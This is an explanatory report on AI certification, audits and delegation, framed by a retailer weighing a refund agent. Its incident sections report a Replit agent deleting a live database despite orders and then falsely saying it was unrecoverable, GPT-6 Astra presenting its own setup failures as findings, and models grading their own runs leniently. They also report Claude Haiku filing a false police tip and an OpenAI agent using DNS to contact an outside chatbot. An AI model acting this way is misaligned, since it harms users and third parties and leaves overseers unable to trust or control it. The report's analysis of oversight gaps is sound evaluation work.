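Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues later tested certificates on an AI system that people actually used. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre behind the study, reports that the certificates raised users' expectations beyond what a certificate can guarantee. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises the study in more detail, but the firm offers consulting on AI governance and so has an interest in making certification look useful.

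According to this summary, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people with a certified system trusted it more than people with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19 on the rating scale) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After use, their trust depended mainly on the system's reliability, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

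OwnYourAI also reports that certificates led to more appropriate reliance, because people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. But appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice, and the summary doesn't give the rate at which people accepted wrong advice. Without that rate, it is unclear whether the certificate improved people's judgement or only made them accept more advice, right or wrong.

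If these results hold up, a certificate matters most before the buyer has any experience of the system. For everyday refund errors, the clerks' own experience would soon outweigh it. But clerks can't see some errors, such as a slight bias against one group of customers, so for those errors people would go on trusting the certificate whether or not it was sound. The small drop in vigilance is also a reason to keep checking a certified agent's work.

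### What users worry about

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews in which 80,508 users of its assistant Claude, from 159 countries, described their hopes and fears to an AI interviewer during one week of December 2025. The most common concern was unreliability, raised by 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%), which includes AI making decisions without oversight. People named 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability was not necessarily the main worry of those who raised it.

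Anthropic also counted how many people mentioned certain benefits and harms anywhere in the interview. It found that 22% said AI helped them make better decisions, while 37% said its unreliability got in the way of good ones. Of the five pairs of benefits and harms compared, this was the only one in which more people mentioned the harm than the benefit. Of those who mentioned the harm, 79% had experienced it themselves.

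Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report actual benefits for their decisions. People evidently keep using a tool they know to be unreliable. One American respondent described a permanent "fact-check tax", because everything an assistant says becomes suspect when it sounds sure but is often wrong.

Anthropic sells Claude, and its own model conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories. The company had little to gain from putting unreliability at the top of the list, which makes that result more believable. But the interviewer asked about hopes first. The respondents had also found Claude useful enough to keep using it, so people who had given up on AI because of its mistakes were probably missing. The percentages therefore don't describe the general public or the managers who buy AI for firms.

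Americans in general seem to want someone other than the developers to have a say. In a separate survey by Anthropic, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But people who distrust the companies may not trust an auditor either, especially one the companies pay. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the firms they certify.

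### Wanting proof and paying for it

In the Swiss survey, 81% of respondents preferred an AI system with a label to one without, though the question included no price. Only 55% thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. Respondents rated all four groups of criteria as important, with averages between 77 and 88 out of 100. Ratings this close together give a certifier little idea of what to measure first if it can't afford to measure everything.

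Pfeuffer asked participants what percentage more they would pay for an invented fridge with a better label, while they looked at the two labels side by side. They never had to spend any money. A real shopper also has to weigh the label against the size of the fridge and the rest of the household budget.

The retailer's customers might like proof that the refund agent treats them fairly, but the retailer is the one that buys the agent and would pay for certification. Its interest in a certificate depends on how much money the agent's errors cost it, and an agent that wrongly refuses small claims from customers who then give up may even save it money. A survey could therefore find overwhelming support for certification among customers even if no retailer would pay for it.

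A vendor could measure how much shops value a certificate by selling the same agent with and without one. It would offer both versions to a few hundred shops, vary the extra charge for the certificate at random, and count how many shops chose it at each price. If most took it at 10 euros a month and almost none at 100, the vendor would know that most shops value the certificate at somewhere between 10 and 100 euros a month. The experiment wouldn't measure what the certificate is worth to the shops' customers.

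## Records of AI systems at work: how far delegation goes and what goes wrong

Before deciding how much to delegate to the refund agent, the retailer wants to know how much other firms have delegated and how that turned out. It can learn this from some records of ordinary use, but not from tests or experiments. However, most of these records come from people who chose what to make public.

### What people build agents to do

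*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) treats "skill files" as records of delegation. Each file describes one job for an AI agent and explains how to do it. Writing these instructions takes more commitment than asking a chatbot about a returns policy, which is using AI but not delegating to it. Programmers share skill files on the website GitHub, and a dataset from July 2026 contains 3,797,117 of them. The researchers kept 887,568 after removing files that were unreadable, too short, not in English, unrelated to work or duplicates.

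They compared these with 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. A small language model turned every text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. For each task, the researchers averaged its similarity to all the skills. They then combined the tasks of each occupation into an index:

$$\text{index for an occupation} = w_1 \bar{s}_1 + w_2 \bar{s}_2 + \dots + w_n \bar{s}_n$$

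Here s̄₁ is the average similarity of the first task to all the skills, and w₁ is the task's importance in the occupation. The weights add up to 1.

Computer programmers have the highest index (0.191), followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons have the lowest (0.041). The index rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that require a master's or more. Differences in how much AI tools could help with the work don't fully explain this. Highly paid experts may be unable to spell out their work in advance, or they may prefer not to. Lee and colleagues say they can't distinguish these explanations with their data.

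The results also differ from Frey and Osborne's well-known forecast, made before the arrival of language models, of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. Of the occupations that rank high on either measure, only 33% rank high on both. Two unrelated measures would also overlap by 33% if each ranked half of all occupations high, so the old forecast does not seem to predict where people now build agents.

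The index correlates more strongly with an estimate of what AI can learn to do (0.56) than with records of what people ask Claude to do (0.26). Lee and colleagues infer that people take the trouble to build an agent only where AI can do the work reliably. This is plausible, but a skill file does not show whether the agent succeeded or whether anyone ran it.

Averaging over all skills can also give an occupation with some closely matching skills a lower index than one with none. Suppose 1% of skills have a similarity of 0.8 to an occupation's tasks and the rest have a similarity of 0.05. The occupation's index is then about 0.06. Another occupation, whose tasks vaguely resemble every skill at 0.12, has an index twice as high, even though nobody has built an agent for it. A low index for customer-service clerks would therefore not show that few firms have refund agents. Similar patterns appeared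 in about 53,000 skills from a separate marketplace, but people chose to share those skills too, and a retailer would probably keep its refund instructions private.

A survey of people who run agents gives a better idea of how much freedom the agents have. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases in depth. They found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The survey is a year old and agents have improved a lot since, but it suggests that firms were dealing with unreliable agents by keeping their tasks short and checking the results by hand, which is roughly what the retailer would do during a trial.

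### How much Anthropic and OpenAI delegate

AI developers have probably delegated more of their own work to AI than most firms have. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026).

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that "led" refers to the second-highest of six levels of automation. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. One level lower, the AI does large parts of the work, but people make the decisions and put the parts together. More than 90% of the work was at that lower level or above, and Anthropic says Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

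The 26% figure is probably an upper limit for delegation as defined here, where a person at most approves what the AI has prepared, because some of these people also corrected the AI along the way. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and in the simulated office work some models graded their own runs too leniently. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the share of AI-led work as one of three measures that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor.

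Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, distinguish between handing over the work, the review of the work and the decisions. Handing over the review has gone surprisingly far. Anthropic's monitoring programs flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged records and at most one in a million of all records. At that rate, the retailer's clerks would read one refund decision about every eight years. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic's staff read records already flagged as suspicious, but the flagging only helps if the monitors work, and they may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

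People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. In one recent Anthropic project, though, agents designed all the experiments and people only set the direction. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but has not yet specified which.

### Testing for rubber-stamping

Human approval achieves little if people rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers secretly told people's AI agents which option to favour. The people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

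Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring rubber-stamping by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones people overrule. They point out that American airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiner knows.

A manager who rejected every proposal would catch all the flawed ones, so a company should also record how many sound proposals people overrule. Major decisions are rare, so a company can run few tests on them. If it plants five flawed proposals a year and its managers overrule all five, it can be 95% confident only that they catch more than 55% of such flaws. Refunds are frequent enough for a much more precise result. In either case, people who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, so the measured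 share will probably be too high.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of this kind on its human reviewers. Apollo Research has tested both companies' automated monitors, so it may gain from wider demand for such tests, but a firm could try the proposal cheaply without hiring anybody.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. It gave six models eleven tasks from its own work in October 2026, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

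In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work against the requirements it has for employees' work, so a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes would be easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only its conclusions might have believed them.

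Epoch published another round with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The table compares the leading models' results with their scores on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5.2's index score comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

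| Model | Round | Epoch's index | Average on Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

The two November models' index scores were too close to help an employer choose between them, but the models were 17 points apart on Epoch's work. The update from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 Astra also seems to have raised the model's index score by several points without improving its work for Epoch. That comparison is less certain, because Epoch may have changed the tasks or the grading between rounds.

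The 17-point difference is uncertain. If the November round also had about eleven tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks (an invented but reasonable figure), the true average gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. The graders also judged partly by Epoch's taste, for example in charts. Judging by taste weakens a general ranking of models, but it is appropriate in an employer's trial because the work has to satisfy that employer.

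An index can also hide differences between kinds of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee breaks down the older models' scores by kind of work. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Epoch's October newsletter gives them 169 and 166. This discrepancy fits the ADeLe Team's objection that the scale of such an index shifts.

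A more realistic benchmark would not necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, developed with 14 specialised data companies. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. So two tests based on realistic work rank the same two models in opposite orders. Both rankings may be right for the tasks tested, but those tasks don't include refunds.

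Epoch now partly automates one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. That success rate is good enough because a colleague can see at a glance that a chart is bad and ask for another. It would not be enough for the retailer's refunds, where the agent has to be right in at least 96% of cases.

### Air Canada's chatbot

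In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, a rule published on another page of its website. Air Canada refused to pay, and argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

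Air Canada had delegated only the explanation of its rules to a chatbot, and its staff still decided on the refund. A fairly simple test, asking the chatbot about each fare rule and comparing its answers with the website, would probably have caught the error. A certificate of general reasoning ability would not have helped, because the chatbot's answer would have been reasonable for an airline with a different policy.

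The customer bore the loss at first, and the airline took it on only because he was willing to go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Most people in his position would probably have given up, so liability may do little to discourage small errors like this.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit, and described the experience in public posts. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, which was false. Lemkin recovered the records but lost a good deal of time. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and offered him a refund.

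Lemkin had delegated the programming and, without really intending to, control over the live data. An ability test wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the agent was able to write software. A reliability test might have, if the tester had told the agent to stop and then given it a reason to continue. But if an agent ignores such an order once in 1,000 sessions, a tester needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it do so.

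Checking the agent's permissions would have been much quicker. An auditor who saw that it could delete live data could have objected without running it. Replit responded along these lines by separating development databases from live ones. A cap on refunds in the retailer's payment system would serve the same purpose.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This was one of the unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October, all of which took place during its evaluations and internal use of Claude. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

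Here the people at risk had nothing to do with the AI system. A more believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. A certificate based only on how well an agent serves its buyer would not account for such harm.

Testing the model beforehand on a copy of the police website could have shown whether it was inclined to submit invented information. Such tests also have to be safe, because an agent connected to the real internet can do damage during an evaluation. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A certifier testing the refund agent should likewise use a copy of the payment system, even though the agent can then recognise the test more easily.

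### The agent that OpenAI took hours to stop

In another case from 2026, reported by Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to contact a chatbot outside the company. A monitoring program flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the agent until two and a half hours after the review began.

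OpenAI had delegated the agent's work and the first check on it, but people still decided whether to stop the agent. A test of the agent alone would not have measured how long they took to stop it. If the retailer's agent worked around the clock and the clerks took just as long, it could decide about 40 more requests and lose up to 4,000 euros before they stopped it.

A firm can test its response in advance by staging a harmless fault and timing how long it takes to notice, review and stop it. It should also stage many faults at once. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but how much faster is unclear.

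### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

These cases show that certain failures can happen, and testers can turn each one into a new test. They don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody has published how many questions Air Canada's chatbot answered correctly or how many databases Replit's agents left alone. The number of incidents that become public depends on four things:

$$\text{public incidents} = \text{decisions} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share made public}$$

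A made-up comparison of two refund agents shows how misleading the number can be.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 8% |
| Failures that someone notices | 50% | 20% |
| Noticed failures that become public | 1% | 0.5% |
| Public incidents | 50 | 8 |

A retailer that counted news stories would choose agent B, although it fails eight times as often. Even if the retailer knew how many decisions each agent had made, it would calculate 5 reported incidents per 100,000 decisions for A and 8 for B, and would think the two nearly equal. For the same reason, a rise in reported incidents from one year to the next might mean only that people use more agents or watch them more closely.

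How cases become public also affects which failures people hear about. Moffatt went to a tribunal, and Lemkin had a large audience for his posts. In the other two cases, the developer disclosed what its model had done. A customer who wrongly loses a 20-euro refund will seldom leave a public record, so the records contain few of the small, frequent errors that would cause most of the retailer's losses. The records also make careful firms look bad, because a firm that monitors its agents and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither.

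Outside researchers can correct for some of this if a firm lets them see its internal data, but the firm may still control what they publish. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Yet in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said, probably rightly, that the information could help competitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic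 devotes to safety was dropped from the assessment partway through.

They want governments to set a common standard for what AI developers report about delegation, because each company now chooses its own measures and when to publish them. The retailer has an easier task with its own agent, provided it starts keeping records before a problem arises. If it keeps the results of the clerks' monthly random checks, then when a customer complains about a wrongly refused refund, it can tell whether the agent makes such errors once in 50 decisions or once in 5,000.

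## Certificates and outside audits now offered for AI

A retailer that asks its vendor for a certificate may receive one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or for AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the vendor as an organisation, while AIUC-1 also involves testing the agent.

### ISO/IEC 42001: how the vendor manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks whether they do what the documents require.

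ISO/IEC (2025) published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that issue these certificates. One of them, the British standards body BSI, is accredited by American, Dutch and British services, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

The standard largely lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A vendor could measure that its refund agent fails 8% of the time, record the figure, judge it tolerable and still pass the audit. The auditor would have made no mistake, but the retailer would still lose money on the agent's decisions. The certificate does give the retailer some evidence of how the vendor would respond to customer complaints, because someone has to be responsible for investigating them.

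### AIUC-1: controls and tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Trout, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The vendor and the auditor first agree on which agent to certify. The auditor then collects evidence about the vendor's controls. Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, says this evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests, which include attempts to trick the agent. The auditor sends its final report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Schellman (2026) was the first firm authorised to do these audits, and BSI now does them too.

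The whole certification process takes about four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a certified vendor of customer-service agents. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months.

LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 controls in the January 2026 version. Six of them require tests by outsiders.

| Area | Controls | Controls that require outside tests |
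|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | 0 |
| Security | 9 | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 |
| Society | 2 | 0 |

Most of the other controls concern safeguards, policies and plans, such as keeping logs or naming a person who approves changes. Some overlap with ISO/IEC 42001, and Sensiba advertises this as a head start for firms that already have that certificate. If a vendor has both certificates, some of the evidence they give the retailer is therefore the same.

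### Does AIUC-1 measure ability, teamwork or reliability?

None of the 49 controls measures how demanding a task the agent can do or how well the agent and its human colleagues perform together. A vendor has to flag risky outputs for human review and let people intervene, but the standard doesn't require it to measure how many of the flagged errors the reviewers catch.

"Reliability" is one of the six areas, but it has a narrower meaning than in Rabanser and colleagues' work. Two of its four controls cover hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The other two cover tool calls, the commands through which an agent uses an email or payment system. The vendor must have safeguards against each problem, and outsiders must test for it every three months. The list doesn't require repeated runs of the same task, tests with broken tools, or a check of the agent's stated confidence.

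The hallucination test, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires qualified testers and a report of their methods, findings and the vendor's response. It sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. Two vendors whose agents invent facts in 1% and 5% of replies could both produce the required report, and AIUC and the auditor would have to decide whether 5% is too much.

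AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of a refund agent. The risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The vendor shows how it restricts the agent's tools and limits the size or number of payments, and that it records every call. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

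This is a good test of permissions, but most of the retailer's losses would come from decisions the agent is allowed to make. An agent that may pay up to 50 euros stays within its permissions if it pays 40 euros that the retailer doesn't owe, or if it refuses a customer who was entitled to the money.

The standard does allow for testing such errors, because a vendor can add its own high-risk outputs to its list of risks, and outsiders must then test for these every three months. The retailer could ask its vendor to add "wrong refund decision" to the list, with a maximum error rate and at least 299 independent trials. Otherwise the certificate may not cover the error that matters most to the retailer.

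In the same document, AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether the deployed agent is under proper control. It recommends testing how agents interact with each other, which the January list does not mention. It also recommends a targeted reassessment after changes to the model, tools, permissions or customers. This goes further than testing every three months, which could miss a model that the vendor introduced and replaced between tests.

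### KPMG's interview agent

The accounting firm KPMG has certificates of both kinds. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, from November 2025, covers how the firm governs AI. In 2026 the firm announced an AIUC-1 certificate for a single agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and summarises their expertise for use in client work.

CFO Dive reports that the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests, including for hallucinations, harmful content and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads. The tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees the responsible use of AI in KPMG's American business, said the certificate was evidence of rigour but "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". She also said that not every agent needs a certificate, and that the amount of testing should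 depend on what the agent can do and the harm it could cause.

Nine hundred independent trials without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 0.33%. But the 900 tests covered several problems. If they were spread evenly over six, each problem got 150 tests, and a perfect result would only rule out rates above 2%. An agent with "no critical or major vulnerabilities" may also have any number of minor ones. And testers choose attacks that are likely to cause trouble, so the results are a poor estimate of how often the agent errs in ordinary interviews.

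Suppose a tax specialist tells the agent that a relief is available only to companies with fewer than 50 employees, and the agent's summary leaves out that condition. A colleague might then give a larger company the wrong advice. A test for hallucinations looks for statements the agent made up, so it could easily miss this omission. KPMG could find such omissions by having specialists check a random sample of summaries of their own interviews. It would also have to check whether colleagues notice the omissions before advising a client to find out whether the omissions matter.

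Tahirkheli's remark is more candid than most announcements of this kind. Many companies can claim to be first because the categories are so narrow. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI for audit work, calls itself the first certified AI platform in audit and advisory. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine calls itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform". KPMG is the first of the Big Four accounting firms to be certified.

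### The accountants' scheme

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a joint certification with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, such as those for security and confidentiality. American business customers routinely ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report.

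The scheme is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The AICPA is also taking comments on new criteria for the SOC 2 half until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | One agent and the controls around it | A service company's controls |
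| Who issues it | A certification body, usually accredited | AIUC, after an audit by a firm AIUC has approved | An accounting firm |
| Main evidence | Documents, interviews, records | The same, plus technical tests | Documents and tests of controls |
| Period | Usually three years, with yearly checks | One year, with tests every three months | A date or a past period, often 6 to 12 months |
| Who pays | The organisation | The vendor | The service company |

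Combining the last two should give the retailer better evidence that the vendor protects customers' data and limits what the agent can do, but it adds no measure of how often the agent decides correctly.

### AIUC's several roles

Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes how AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. No single company controls all of these steps for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser compares AIUC's arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

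AIUC's founders reply that careless certificates would cost them money, because AIUC would bear the losses on the agents it insures. This is a real incentive, which credit rating agencies lacked. But it works only for agents that AIUC insures and losses that lead to a claim. A customer who gives up on a 20-euro refund costs the insurer nothing. I therefore expect the incentive to make AIUC careful about data leaks and runaway payments, but much less careful about small wrong decisions.

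The vendor also chooses its auditor, and it has a lot of freedom over what to submit because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". It could certify an agent that only answers questions about deliveries and then sell the retailer one that issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model version, tools and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate. He also warns that vendors can satisfy some of the safety controls with documents alone.

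### Would another assessor reach the same verdict?

A certificate is worth little if the result depends on who did the assessment. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for AI judges in *AgentStripes*. Their method gives a specific release of an agent between 0 and 7 "stripes" for how well it is engineered. It checks 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue indefinitely and whether costly actions need approval. Language models rate the evidence for each capability from 0 to 3, and fixed rules turn the ratings into stripes. An agent can get at most two stripes from its code and documents alone. To award more, the method requires someone to demonstrate the safety features in actual runs.

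The researchers rated 30 public agent projects using only their code and documents. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The judges could not decide on the other 12 because they had not seen the files they needed.

When judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of evidence changed. The judges were therefore fairly consistent, but the results depended heavily on which evidence they saw. That is a concern for any scheme in which the vendor decides what to submit and pays the firm that collects the evidence.

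Agreement on a final level can also hide disagreement on individual items. Suppose two judges look for a safeguard in 100 agents. Each finds it in five, but never in the same ones, so both say "missing" for 90 agents and they disagree about the other ten. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds good. Statisticians correct for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected by chance}}{1 - \text{expected by chance}}$$

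Two judges who each said "missing" 95% of the time at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of agents. The corrected figure is (0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Corrected agreement can range from almost nothing to very high depending on the item, and it can be lowest where a safeguard is rare. Naik and colleagues warn about this effect and also report agreement on the decisions that set the level.

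The study is limited because the researchers changed the rules after seeing the first results, they have not yet shown that agents with more stripes cause less harm, and judges from the same family of models may make the same mistakes. It also provides no direct evidence about human auditors. AIUC could test them by sending each of 30 agents to two auditing firms, without telling either firm about the other, and publishing how often both reached the same conclusion.

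### Public rules in December 2026

No government requires the retailer to buy a certified refund agent. Current and planned rules mostly cover the developers of the largest models and decisions that affect people more seriously than a refund does.

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, AI developers made voluntary commitments that include outside audits. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will check against are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. This gap need not undermine the audits, since the work can start later, but an audit in ISO/IEC's sense requires a standard set beforehand.

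The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to hire people or assess credit. Among other things, their providers must state how accurate the system is, which is closer to what the retailer wants than anything in AIUC-1. But most of these providers will assess their own compliance. Outside assessment is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

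Britain has tried to develop a market for AI assurance instead of requiring audits. In 2024 the UK government counted 524 companies in that market, contributing about £1 billion to the economy, and thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI were removed. Firms that independently assess other companies' systems were only a small part of it. The official website now marks the roadmap for this market as a paper of the previous government, so it is unclear how much of the plan will survive.

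The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American proposals from states, Congress, the executive branch and industry. It lists advantages of outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise, but notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to. One industry proposal is a draft federal bill from Anthropic, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, so the value of an evaluation would depend heavily on the evaluator's reputation. The government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

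### New York City's hiring law

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

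$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set an acceptable ratio or require auditors to check whether the tool selects good employees. A tool that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1, which is a nearly perfect audit result.

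For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for the published audits, with the help of 155 students. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does, so the missing audits don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The compliance rate would be under 5% if all 391 employers used such tools, but 50% if only 36 did. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is illegal or unnecessary. An employer with embarrassing results also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

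For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the system, including auditors. They found that the law was too vague about who counts as an independent auditor and what an audit must include, and that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. Two years later, Desai made a similar complaint about the White House Accord.

The city did little to find violations. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Relying on complaints was never likely to work well, because most rejected candidates don't know that a tool screened them, let alone that an audit is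 missing.

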